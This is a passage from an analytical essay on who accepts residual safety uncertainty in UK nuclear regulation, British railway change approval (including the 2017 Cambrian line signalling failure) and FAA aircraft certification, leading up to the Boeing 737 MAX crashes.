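The licensee's nuclear safety committee sees the case next. Condition 13 requires at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the licensee's operations, so a committee of six insiders and one outsider would meet the numerical rule. This rule alone ensures little independence, but ONR strengthens that independence by approving the committee's terms of reference and can have a member removed.

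The committee only advises. *Licence Condition 13* (2024), another ONR guide for inspectors, says licensees should not ask the committee to "agree", "endorse" or "approve" anything. Like the Ministry of Defence's use of different verbs for different signatures, this restriction keeps advice from being mistaken for acceptance.

If management rejects the committee's advice, it must record its reasons, share them with the committee's chair and notify ONR. This duty applies only to advice that, if ignored, could significantly harm nuclear safety or lead to a breach of a licence condition. If the committee merely lists the weld as a point to consider, management can disregard it without telling ONR. The licensee must still send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days, so an attentive inspector could find the point there.

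Senior management decides whether to accept the remaining uncertainty, and the board oversees that decision. A company may call one of its managers the "safety case owner", but the company keeps the legal responsibility. British military aviation, by contrast, relies on named commanders. The advantage of company ownership is that a company has money and engineers, and remains responsible when managers retire or change jobs. But several managers can take part in a decision without any of them feeling that it was theirs, as with the Nimrod. The written reasons for rejecting advice partly remedy this, because they at least show that somebody knew about the gap.

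### What ONR can stop

ONR wants licensees to submit a safety case only after their final internal committee has cleared it. When time is short, inspectors may read a mature draft, but they should give no formal feedback until the licensee submits the case. Otherwise a licensee might send in an unfinished argument and rely on inspectors to find its weaknesses.

ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) lists the six "primary powers" that the licence conditions give ONR. A licensee that fails to comply with one commits an offence.

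| Primary power | What ONR does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Names a matter that ONR must see or release | Picks the stages of a modification that need its consent |
| Approval | Approves a document, which the licensee then cannot change alone | Terms of reference for the safety committee |
| Consent | Releases an activity | Lets a licensee start up a plant that ONR had ordered shut |
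| Direction | Gives an order | Shuts down a plant |
| Agreement | Allows a departure from an existing rule | Extends the time between inspections of a component |
| Notification | Gives formal notice that triggers a duty | Calls in the safety case for a new plant before it operates |

ONR comes closest to accepting an assurance deficit alongside the licensee when it gives its agreement. For example, if a licensee wants to run a component past its inspection date, ONR may agree to extend the interval. Until the inspection takes place, both have less information about the component than the maintenance schedule was meant to provide.

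ONR often relies on "derived powers", which are milder than its primary powers. Under these arrangements, a licensee commits in its own procedures to wait for ONR's release before starting certain work. These commitments have no statutory basis, but ONR can use its primary powers if a licensee breaks one.

Many changes go ahead without any release. Licensees can usually make their lowest class of modification under their own procedures, and ONR may take other safety cases "for information only". So the licensee's classification of the cooling pipe could determine whether anybody at ONR examines the argument about the weld. ONR warns inspectors to watch for activities classified too low and for large projects that licensees have split into several small ones. The military risk grid has the same weakness.

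### Why ONR steps in early

A hold point is a point in a project that the licensee may not pass without ONR's permission. ONR sometimes sets hold points during construction, when there may be no immediate nuclear danger, partly to stop the licensee from closing off options it will need later.

Without an early hold point, a licensee could make a gap acceptable under the reasonable practicability test simply by building over it. Suppose that inspecting the weld with special equipment would cost £50,000 today but £5 million once builders have encased the pipe in concrete, and that the expected harm from leaving the gap, multiplied by the disproportion factor, comes to £200,000. Today the licensee has to pay for the inspection. After the concrete sets, it can argue that £5 million is grossly disproportionate and that the gap may stay, even though nobody has learned anything new about the weld.

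When the evidence is uncertain, ONR tries to establish where the uncertainty comes from, how large it is, what would reduce it and what effect it might have. For exceptional decisions, it has an enhanced procedure in which the official in charge consults other senior inspectors, who reply in writing without conferring so that they don't influence one another. Each must support the decision, or ONR must resolve the disagreement on the record.

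The triggers for this procedure are a possible temporary increase in risk, heavy reliance on strategic factors, likely outside scrutiny and a likely challenge from the licensee. A large gap in the evidence is not a trigger by itself. ONR could therefore give less internal scrutiny to an obscure decision based on very little evidence than to a well-supported decision likely to attract press coverage.

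### Permission leaves the risk with the licensee

ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* places primary responsibility for safety on the licensee. ONR can refuse a release or withdraw one it has already given, but giving a release does not shift that responsibility or mean that ONR has accepted the risk.

There are good reasons beyond legal caution for the licensee, rather than ONR, to accept the remaining uncertainty. ONR's specialists examine only a sample of the case, so they cannot vouch for the parts they did not read. The licensee also controls the plant every day, whereas ONR only visits. If ONR made the decision, it would have to criticise itself whenever an inspection went badly.

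In practice, two parties must approve the weld, but only one is responsible for the result. ONR, the other party, has a role similar to that of the user representative in American defence acquisition, except that the user representative belongs to the organisation that will face the danger.

The licensee's acceptance also has a time limit. Condition 15 requires periodic reviews of safety cases, and ONR expects them no more than ten years apart unless there is a robust justification. If a review shows that the licensee cannot justify running the plant for the whole next period, it needs an adequate case for the time being, a plan for reaching a safe shutdown date, and a way to manage the uncertainty until then. This differs from defence, where duty holders reconsider inherited risks when they take up a post.

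### Gaps in a design that nobody has bought

A reactor designer can ask ONR for a Generic Design Assessment of a new design before any company has applied to build it. Some of the evidence cannot exist yet, because nobody has chosen the pump supplier or written the operating instructions.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can accept a reactor design despite a gap in its safety case and record the gap as an "assessment finding", which a future licensee must resolve during detailed design, construction or commissioning. This conditional acceptance does not authorise anyone to build the reactor. ONR can later use hold points to check that the licensee has resolved the finding before the stage at which it matters.

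A designer can leave gaps in the evidence that its customer must later close. The designer has some reason to pass on the difficult evidence, and the customer may not yet exist when ONR writes the finding. A sensible buyer would read the list of findings before agreeing a price. ONR requires a formal handover, with clear acceptance, whenever responsibility for a safety case changes significantly.

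World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR is also working towards regulating fleets of identical reactors. In a fleet, the first licensee to close a finding may have done most of the work for all the others, but if it closes the finding badly, every reactor has the same flaw.

### The American finding

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes "adequate protection" of public health and safety the American standard. Before a plant may operate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find reasonable assurance that the plant meets this standard. The company supplies the evidence and must run the plant safely, but the NRC decides whether the evidence is good enough.

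In the NRC's standard of "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", the two parts correspond roughly to the two arguments in a safety case: adequate protection concerns how safe the plant is, and reasonable assurance concerns how sure anyone can be of that. Because reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, the NRC accepts some residual assurance deficit every time it makes the finding. British law leaves accepting the deficit to the licensee, even when ONR has to give permission.

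American regulators can also leave a gap in safety assurance open from one licensing stage to the next. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court let the NRC's predecessor permit construction of an experimental reactor in Michigan while safety questions remained open. The company was building at its own risk, because the regulator still had to make a full safety finding before the reactor could operate. Justice Douglas dissented, fearing that once a company had spent millions, momentum would favor the company rather than the public. That would put the regulator under pressure to let the reactor operate.

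In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC may consider cost only when it requires safety beyond that level. Adequate protection is therefore closer to the British limit of tolerability than to ALARP, which takes cost into account.

An advantage of the American arrangement is that a public body commits itself before an accident, instead of leaving a court to decide afterwards whether a company judged correctly. But everyone has to wait for the regulator. In *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, Finan (2026) names the NRC's capacity for timely reviews as one of the problems that wider permitting reform would not solve. In September 2026, a House committee unanimously advanced six bills on nuclear regulation, covering issues such as staffing, mandatory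 hearings and independent technical review.

### The 2025 review

Britain's arrangements came under attack in November 2025, when a taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, reported to the prime minister. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, called for a "radical reset" and made 47 recommendations. Three of them concern who accepts uncertainty:

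- The government, not individual regulators, should define how much nuclear risk is tolerable.
- Safety cases should again be documents for duty holders to use, instead of paperwork for winning regulatory approval.
- A single Commission for Nuclear Regulation should make the final decision on all major regulatory questions, after hearing regulators, industry and others in public where national security allows.

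Fingleton argues that people become averse to risk because the system punishes failure but cannot reward success. Fingleton also argues that because much of the industry is close to a monopoly, it has little financial reason to cut costs or challenge a regulator that asks for too much.

If this is right, neither the licensee nor ONR has much reason to declare a gap small enough to leave unresolved. The licensee still makes the formal decision about the weld, but it may be basing that decision on what it expects ONR to accept. That would be a serious criticism of the British system, because the licensee's ownership would be mostly nominal. It is also hard for outsiders to test, since a long safety case could reflect either the licensee's fear of its regulator or the complexity of the reactor.

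One objection to giving ministers a say in which risks are tolerable is that a minister who has promised a power station has a motive to find its risks tolerable. The government wants new nuclear power stations and is renewing the nuclear deterrent, and Fingleton took both commitments as given. The counterargument is that tolerability is a social judgement and that ministers, unlike inspectors, answer to voters. But Fingleton also reports that most of the organisations the taskforce consulted stressed how much people trust Britain's regulators, and that this trust matters for public confidence in nuclear technology. Some of that trust presumably depends on the regulators' independence from ministers.

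A national standard would also leave most of the difficulty with assurance deficits unresolved, because someone would still have to judge whether the evidence showed that the plant met the standard. If the government set the highest yearly chance of death that a power station may impose on its neighbours, the licensee would know what it had to achieve, but it would still not know whether the weld was cracked.

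Some of the public opposition, such as The Wildlife Trusts' *Reaction* (2026), concerned changes to the laws that protect nature, not who sets tolerable risk.

### What has changed since

The UK government published its response, *Building our nuclear nation*, on 13 March 2026 and agreed that regulation had become fragmented, overly cautious and too slow. According to Minhinick's legal commentary, also titled *Building our nuclear nation*, the government accepted "the principle" of all 47 recommendations. The chancellor of the exchequer also wrote to regulators and the industry, asking them, among other things, to consider whether the people responsible for managing risk were equipped and empowered to make proportionate judgements about acceptable risk.

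ONR's June 2026 guide is shorter and less repetitive than the two guides it replaced, but ONR says the guide does not fundamentally change the standards it expects. The safety case for the cooling pipe would still need an explanation of the weld.

The larger change would come from the Safety Assessment Principles, which ONR's inspectors use to judge safety cases. ONR has been revising them. An expert panel's findings on tolerable risk are supposed to inform the new version, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final text.

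The government has been slower with its own part. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. ONR could therefore finish its principles before the government defines the level of risk they are meant to reflect.

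The proposed commission needs legislation. In the meantime, ONR is the interim lead regulator for nuclear fission and coordinates the other bodies involved (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* says the government expects the commission to be fully working by summer 2028, and describes a body that would resolve disagreements regulators cannot settle between themselves. That role is much narrower than Fingleton's version, in which the commission is the final arbiter of every major decision. If ONR and the other regulators all agreed about the cooling pipe, the narrower commission might never consider the weld.

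## Who accepts remaining uncertainty on the railways?

In Britain in the 1990s, the company that owned the track accepted the safety cases of the companies that ran trains on it. A regulator then took over this role. Today a company that wants to change the main-line railway accepts the remaining uncertainty itself, after an independent assessor has reported on its work. A signalling failure in Wales in 2017 exposed a gap that had got past the supplier, the assessor and the track owner without any of them deciding to accept it.

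### From the track owner to the regulator

After the government privatised British Rail, Railtrack owned the track and signals, and other companies ran the trains. Under the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994, each had to write a safety case. HSE accepted Railtrack's, and Railtrack accepted the train operators'.

Railtrack could not accept anyone else's safety case until HSE had accepted Railtrack's own. That case had to explain how Railtrack would scrutinise the operators' cases and what criteria it would use. HSE therefore approved Railtrack's process for assessing cases and left the individual decisions to Railtrack. This made some sense because Railtrack knew the routes and somebody had to make sure that all the operators' procedures fitted together.

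But Railtrack earned its income from the companies whose cases it accepted, and it had helped to create many of the hazards. On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, and 31 people died. The driver was newly qualified, and Thames Trains had trained him poorly. Railtrack was responsible for the signal, which was hard to see and which drivers had passed at red eight times in the previous six years. If Railtrack had pressed Thames Trains on how it prepared drivers for that signal, Railtrack would have had to explain why the signal was still so hard to see.

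*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* ended this conflict of interest by making HSE responsible for accepting the operators' safety cases. HSE also continued to accept the track owner's. Ministers made the change before Lord Cullen had finished his public inquiry into the crash.

### Certificates replace safety cases

The next change came mainly from European law rather than from accidents. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) explains that Britain had to implement a directive aimed at creating a single market in rail services, which differing national safety regimes hindered.

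Since 2006, a main-line train operator has needed a safety certificate instead of an accepted safety case. The certificate shows that the regulator has accepted the company's safety management system, meaning its standing arrangements for finding and controlling risks. Responsibility for regulating rail safety also moved from HSE to the body now called the Office of Rail and Road (ORR).

A certificate shows only that a company has a sound way of judging whether its operations are safe enough. The rail regulator can therefore accept a company's procedures without knowing about a gap in the evidence for a particular signal.

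Network Rail, which had replaced Railtrack, objected to losing a rule that made operators comply with its safety case. The Department for Transport replied that the directive required all the companies to cooperate as "equal players in a shared system".

The 2006 regulations also ended the regulator's formal approval of new works and equipment. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, thought that regulators should give direct approval only in the highest-risk areas and that new railway equipment was not one of them. It believed the company introducing the equipment was best placed to control the risks. Inspectors would also have more time for serious problems.

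Heritage railways wanted to keep the old system, under which inspectors approved their projects, mostly without charge. Light rail operators feared that builders, under commercial pressure to hand over a finished line, would leave safety risks for the operator to sort out. Reactor designers have a similar incentive to leave difficult evidence to their customers. The government replied that railway inspectors would make everyone comply with the rules. It also gave tramways and heritage railways two more years to apply for approval under the old system.

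### The proposer decides

The present method for significant changes to the main line comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). Britain kept an amended version after leaving the European Union, and ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) explains how it works. The company making the change, usually a train operator or the track owner, is called the "proposer".

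1. The proposer decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, how hard it would be to monitor or reverse, and whether other recent changes add to it.
2. If the change is significant, the proposer defines the system, records its assumptions and lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard.
3. It then chooses how to show that each risk is acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that has proved safe in use, or estimate the risk directly.
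4. It shows that the system meets the safety requirements that follow from this analysis, and keeps track of every hazard in a formal record.
5. An independent assessment body, which the proposer should have appointed early in the process, reports on how well the proposer applied the method and on the results.
6. The proposer signs a declaration that "all identified hazards and associated risks are controlled to an acceptable level".

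Under the European Commission's regulation, the proposer of a change has the final authority to accept it, and the assessor cannot veto that decision. The proposer is responsible for "determining if and how to take into account the conclusions" of the assessor's report, and must justify and document any disagreement with it. The regulation defines "safety acceptance" as a status that the proposer gives to the change.

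The assessor also cannot question the proposer's initial decision about whether a change is significant. If the proposer classes a change as insignificant, the law requires only a record of the reasons, not an independent assessment, although the rail regulator may check how the proposer reached its decision. Companies may not split a significant change into several small ones to avoid the process. ONR's inspectors watch for the same practice in nuclear power.

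The declaration covers only *identified* hazards. It also doesn't include the proposer's level of confidence, so a company with strong evidence signs the same declaration as one with barely enough.

Confidence matters a good deal here because some of the targets are far too strict for testing to confirm. If the failure of an electronic function could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths, a proposer that estimates the risk directly need not reduce it further after showing that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous running. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take roughly 340,000 years without a failure, by the formula used earlier for the aircraft fuel seal. A thousand identical units would still need about 340 years. The proposer therefore has to rely mostly on arguments about the design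 and the care that went into it, and a mistake in those arguments can be much more likely than the failure itself.

### What the regulator then checks

For many changes, the company files the declaration and needs no further permission. Others, such as some new trains and signalling, need the rail regulator's authorisation before they enter service. In those cases, according to ORR, the proposer submits the assessor's report with its other documents and records any disagreement with the report in the technical file.

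The regulator takes the report into account, but it must accept the proposer's declaration unless it can demonstrate "a substantial safety risk". Under the European Commission's text, the regulator must meet the same condition to request additional checks or risk analyses.

This rule is awkward to apply to assurance deficits. Suppose a signalling supplier has never run control-flow analysis on its software, and an official at the regulator suspects an infinite loop. The regulator would have to demonstrate a substantial risk before it could insist on the analysis, but the analysis is what would show whether there is one. Sometimes the missing work might itself be enough to demonstrate the risk, for instance if the software controlled something very dangerous. In general, though, the regulator is in a much weaker position than ONR, which can withhold its release of a nuclear activity because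 the evidence is inadequate.

The rule is meant to prevent duplicate testing. If every national authority could ask for its own extra tests, a train that was acceptable in one country might spend years waiting to enter another. The bodies that certify conformity with technical standards do not have to demonstrate a danger, as the regulator does. They may decline to rely on the declaration if they justify and document their doubts about its assumptions or results.

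Accepted gaps can also carry over to later assessments. Once a system has been through the process, no later assessor may reopen the first assessor's report, provided that the conditions of use are the same and the criteria for accepting risk are equivalent. In Britain, this now applies only to reports by assessors within the UK. The rules may change again. According to an April 2026 note in *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, from the rail industry's standards body, RSSB, an updated regulation was still to be released.

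### What independent assessors do

EN 50129, a European standard specific to railway signalling, sets out how an electronic system gains approval. It defines three kinds of safety case. A generic product safety case shows that a reusable component meets its safety target. A generic application safety case does the same for a set of components in a particular kind of use, and a specific application safety case covers one installation.

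An independent safety assessor examines these documents and reports what is wrong with them. In the Welsh project, a panel of Network Rail's own experts received the safety case with the assessor's comments and decided whether to accept it. The Ministry of Defence's chain of signatures separates assessment from acceptance in much the same way.

An assessment body must be independent of the work it assesses, but under the 2013 regulation it can belong to the proposer's own organisation. ORR gives three signs that an in-house assessor is independent enough: a separate line of management, no part in developing the safety measures, and freedom from undue commercial influence. It recommends that the proposer record why it chose an internal or external assessor, and suggests that complex projects may need an external one. The proposer usually chooses the assessor even when it is external.

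A point that nobody can fully settle often becomes a condition on use. A supplier may be unable to show that its software is safe enough alone, but able to show that it would be if somebody checked the output. The regulation requires the proposer to enter such "application conditions" in the hazard record and pass them to whoever has to fit the product safely into the railway. This closes the point for the supplier and obliges the operator to do the check. The arrangement is sensible if the operator can perform the check and the check would catch the fault.

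### The Cambrian line failure

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a check by a person was supposed to make up for shortcomings in the software, but the check could not have worked. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), an independent body that Cullen had recommended after Ladbroke Grove, investigated. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traces the shortcomings through every stage of approval.

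The lines have had no lineside signals since 2011. A control centre in Machynlleth sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits by radio, and the driver reads them on a screen. Late on 19 October 2017, the computer that sends these messages restarted itself, as it did ten to twelve times a year. It kept permanent speed limits through a restart but lost temporary ones, which a second system, GEST, had to reload.

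That night GEST failed to load the seven temporary speed restrictions, but its display showed the signallers that all seven were in place. The signallers let the trains run. The next morning, four trains travelled without the restrictions, which were there to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. One train ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction. Its driver reported the fault, and nobody was hurt.

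Speed restrictions had to reach safety integrity level 4, the highest of four levels, but Ansaldo STS, the supplier, had designed GEST only to level 2. It made up the difference by having signallers compare the display with a printed list after every restart, before releasing the trains.

Some invented figures show why this could have been a good idea. Suppose that GEST fails to load the restrictions once in 10,000 restarts, and that signallers overlook one visible error in 100. If the two failures are independent, trains run without restrictions once in a million restarts, or about once in 91,000 years at 11 restarts a year. But if the fault that stops the upload also makes the display look normal, the signallers have no error to notice, and trains run without restrictions about once in 900 years.

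GEST had exactly this weakness, because the upload and the display depended on the same piece of software. When it stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, the display kept showing the situation before the restart. (Staff deleted the database while trying to restore the service, so the investigators could not confirm the cause.)

Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the software. Nobody had written down that the display needed a separate path for its data, so RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know this. The project's hazard log did require the display to match the data on the signalling computer at all times, but the test meant to confirm this did not cover a failure of the software between the two.

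There was no generic product safety case for GEST, which would probably have exposed the problem if done rigorously. Ansaldo relied instead on the version of GEST it was developing for a French high-speed line, plus an analysis of the differences. The safety report for the Welsh version, which Network Rail countersigned, stated that the French version met its safety requirements but did not mention that the French design was unfinished. The French project later changed its design so that temporary restrictions survived a restart. This happened to remove the danger in France, but the Welsh system was not changed.

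### The finding that the assessor closed

Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, nearly found the gap. It raised an observation in its most serious category because it had seen no report of a full independent assessment of the correct French version. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no product safety case because SNCF, the French state railway, had not asked for one. Ansaldo instead supplied SNCF's review of a document about the whole French signalling system.

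The assessor could then have asked for more evidence or reported its finding to Network Rail's panel. Instead, it closed the observation, concluding that SNCF's review showed the French version had been independently assessed, with no significant issues outstanding.

This was a judgement about evidence, which is an assessor's job, but it had the effect of an acceptance. Once the observation was closed, the panel had much less chance of learning that the usual safety case was missing, and it accepted GEST without having seen that gap. RAIB says only that the panel might possibly have demanded more assurance if the observation had stayed open.

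In one respect this is more worrying than the Nimrod case, where people signed without reading. Lloyd's Register Rail read the documents and asked the right question, but then accepted an answer to a different one. Telling assessors to be diligent would not obviously have prevented that.

Today's duty to document disagreement would not have helped either, because by the end there was none. *Recommendation For Use 02 for AsBos* (2023), from the European Union's rail agency (ERA), restates that assessors must now record their results and any limitations, but a closed observation might still appear as a success. It would be better to send the person who accepts the system a list of every serious finding, including the closed ones, with the evidence that closed each.

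European standards gave Network Rail an active part in setting and reviewing the requirements, so it also had a chance to notice the shortcomings. RAIB thinks it should have done so but probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed documents rigorously. Network Rail had set up expert review groups, but neither they nor the assessor were asked to assess GEST's requirements critically. Another body checked the signalling against European technical standards but did not have to examine GEST in detail.

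Ansaldo came closest to making a deliberate decision. It could have changed the Welsh system's memory after the line opened, as it had in France, but considered this unnecessary because the signallers were checking the display, a safeguard that did not work.

After the incident, staff at first re-entered all the restrictions by hand following a restart and sent a test train to check them. They later switched to a second restart and a check against a separate data log. RAIB recommended a technical solution that met level 4, and a mandatory procedure for Network Rail to follow when it buys software of this kind. The rail regulator closed the recommendation on the procedure in March 2023 (Stewart, 2023, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*). It closed the recommendation on the technical solution a year later, more than six years after the trains had run without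 their speed restrictions (Stewart, 2024, letter of the same title).

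## Who accepts remaining uncertainty in civil aviation?

In civil aviation, a public authority decides whether a design is safe enough. An American airline cannot put a new type of airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has found that the design meets a set of agreed requirements. Nobody writes a single safety case for the whole aircraft or signs a statement accepting the remaining uncertainty. FAA officials approve exceptions one at a time when they see that the rules or the evidence fall short. The manufacturer's employees make many of the ordinary findings on the FAA's behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board and showed that serious dangers can be missed under this arrangement.

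### What the FAA has to find

A type certificate approves a design. The applicant must show that the design meets the airworthiness rules, and the FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. FAA certification is closer to the American nuclear regulator's finding than to the permission Britain's nuclear regulator gives.

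A new version of an old aircraft is easier to certify, because parts that the company has not changed can often stay under older rules. The first 737 received its certificate in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX, its twelfth derivative, by amending that certificate on 8 March 2017.

For software, manufacturers generally follow the DO-178C guideline, which lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out that DO-178C gives no explicit reason why meeting those objectives is enough. The committee that wrote DO-178C therefore accepted, in advance and for every aircraft, whatever the objectives leave unexamined. An engineer may propose another way of meeting an objective, but can't drop it on the grounds that meeting it would cost £50,000 and probably find nothing. Nobody has to account for gaps that the objectives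 don't cover.

Before the MAX crashes, Rushby thought the record was very good. Investigators had traced no serious airliner incidents to faulty software, but some to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. The MAX crashes fit that pattern fairly well. The code ran as Boeing intended, but Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond.

### When the rules or the evidence fall short

The FAA has four main ways to deal with a design that does not fit the rules.

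| Instrument | When the FAA uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Special condition | The design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover adequately | Adds a safety standard for that feature |
| Finding of equivalent safety | The design breaks the letter of a rule | Accepts other features that make up for the breach |
| Exemption | The company asks not to follow a rule | Releases the company from the rule, sometimes for a limited time |
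| Operating limit | The design is safe only under certain conditions | Restricts how pilots may fly the aircraft |

Managers in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service normally sign all four on behalf of the Administrator, who heads the agency.

The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries needed special conditions. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who gave evidence to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in 2019, an FAA specialist had wanted to require a steel structure to contain a battery fire, but superiors overruled the specialist. After two battery fires, the FAA grounded the 787 for several months, and the change that let it fly again included a steel container.

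A company that wants an exemption must explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole and why safety would not suffer. Collins told the committee that managers often grant exemptions that benefit only the company's finances and leave the design less safe than the rule requires. In 2023 Boeing asked for an exemption so that the 737-7, a smaller MAX, could enter service before Boeing had redesigned an engine heater that could overheat in dry air and damage the engine's casing. Until the redesign, safety would have depended on pilots remembering to switch the heater off. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024.

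All four instruments require somebody to identify the shortfall and sign for it, which avoids one fault of the Nimrod safety case. But managers can avoid needing an exception by finding that a disputed design complies.

According to Collins, this happened with the rudder cable of the 737 MAX. When an engine breaks apart, fragments can fly through the fuselage and cut the controls. In 1989 this crippled a DC-10, which crashed at Sioux City, and the FAA later wrote guidance for designers on minimising the hazard. Boeing wanted to keep a rudder control design from the 1960s. In early 2015 the FAA wrote to Boeing that the company had not shown that the design minimised the hazard, but FAA managers later accepted the design.

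Thirteen engineers, a project pilot and four managers disagreed in writing. An expert panel and an internal oversight board also objected. The manager of the FAA directorate responsible for large airliners signed the decision and, in Collins's words, "took responsibility". Collins sat on the oversight board, so this is one side of the argument. The word "minimise" also leaves room for honest disagreement about how much redesign is practical. Whether or not the manager was right, a named official accepted a known gap after hearing the objections, which never happened with the gap that destroyed two aircraft.

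### Findings made by company employees

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates. Thirty years ago it authorised individual engineers at manufacturers to make findings on its behalf, and its own specialists supervised them directly. It now authorises organisations. Boeing's delegated unit, which the FAA (2026) describes as an independent group within the company, can perform certification functions on the agency's behalf.

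There is a good case for delegation because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Collins agrees that it works when they can talk freely with FAA specialists, but he complains that the new system cut the two groups off from each other. Boeing's representatives needed permission before talking to FAA engineers, and the FAA moved towards using audits to find mistakes after an aircraft had entered service. Passengers could therefore be flying on an aircraft while the FAA was still checking whether its design had been approved correctly.

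Collins says managers delegated over 95% of the findings on the 787, made similar decisions on the 737 MAX to suit its schedule and the FAA's limited staff, and directed specialists to hand over 90% or more. Under FAA policy, the agency kept some work, such as interpreting the airworthiness rules. But these percentages are a poor measure of risk, because a single retained finding may matter more than a hundred delegated ones. It would be more useful to know whether the FAA kept the findings that depended on new technology or untested assumptions.

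In Europe, a design organisation approved by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checks its company's designs and declares in its own name that they comply. EASA decides which demonstrations of compliance to examine itself, based on how novel and complex the design is, how serious a failure would be and how well the company has performed. EASA issues the type certificate, but an approved company can approve minor changes on its own.

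In both the European and American systems, the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking. The European system makes it clearer who is making the claim. When a Boeing employee makes a delegated finding, it counts as the FAA's, so someone reading the record could think the agency examined something that no FAA engineer has seen. But the American employee has a formal duty to the FAA, which may help when a boss wants a different answer.

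### What the FAA knew about the software

The larger engines of the 737 MAX tended to push its nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, the software would push the nose down, and could do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

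Boeing relied on pilots to recognise the problem, counter it and switch off the motor that moved the tail. FAA guidance allowed them four seconds to recognise and react to such a fault. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, records that Boeing noted this result in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. The project's chief engineer told the committee that he had not known about the test until 2020.

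Boeing had evidence that its main safeguard might fail, which in the York group's terms is counter-evidence and more serious than a gap. Boeing also did not tell pilots about MCAS, so they could hardly practise for its failure. Unlike the signallers on the Cambrian railway line, who could not see the fault they were supposed to catch, the MAX pilots could feel the fault, but they had to identify it among about half a dozen other warnings, including a violently shaking control column.

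During flight testing, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but did not repeat the analysis of sensor failures it had already completed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, later found that Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the change. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

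The software's classification also mattered. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), an earlier set of findings, criticises Boeing for not classing MCAS as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny. Boeing chose the lower classification partly because it assumed that pilots would cope. That assumption was untested, and the lower classification made it less likely that anyone would test it. A nuclear licensee that puts a modification in too low a class can similarly escape scrutiny.

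The inspector general blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. According to AINonline (2021), weak guidance and certification processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The Columbian reported that FAA engineers did not fully understand the software until after the first crash, and that the agency began asking detailed questions only in January 2019. FAA staff then concluded that Boeing's information had been so unclear and incomplete that even an independent reviewer could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. Their report was still with FAA management when the second aircraft crashed.

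Nobody seems to have knowingly accepted the gap during certification. Some Boeing engineers knew about the slow test pilot and some FAA staff knew about the stronger software, but those who approved the aircraft did not connect the two. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reviewed the certification and found no breach of the regulations. The committee's staff thought that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulations inadequate. They were right that compliance was a poor substitute for asking what remained unknown, although the FAA was also supposed to find that the design had no unsafe feature.

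### The forecast of 15 crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Eight days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with an uncommanded movement of the tail. The FAA had already decided that Boeing must eventually change the software, but it still had to decide whether that aircraft model should fly in the meantime.

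On 3 December, FAA staff calculated the risk. The House committee's final report gives the results:

- Without a fix, there could be more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even with the emergency directive in force.
- The calculation covered an expected 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, and more than 2,900 deaths, including some people on the ground.
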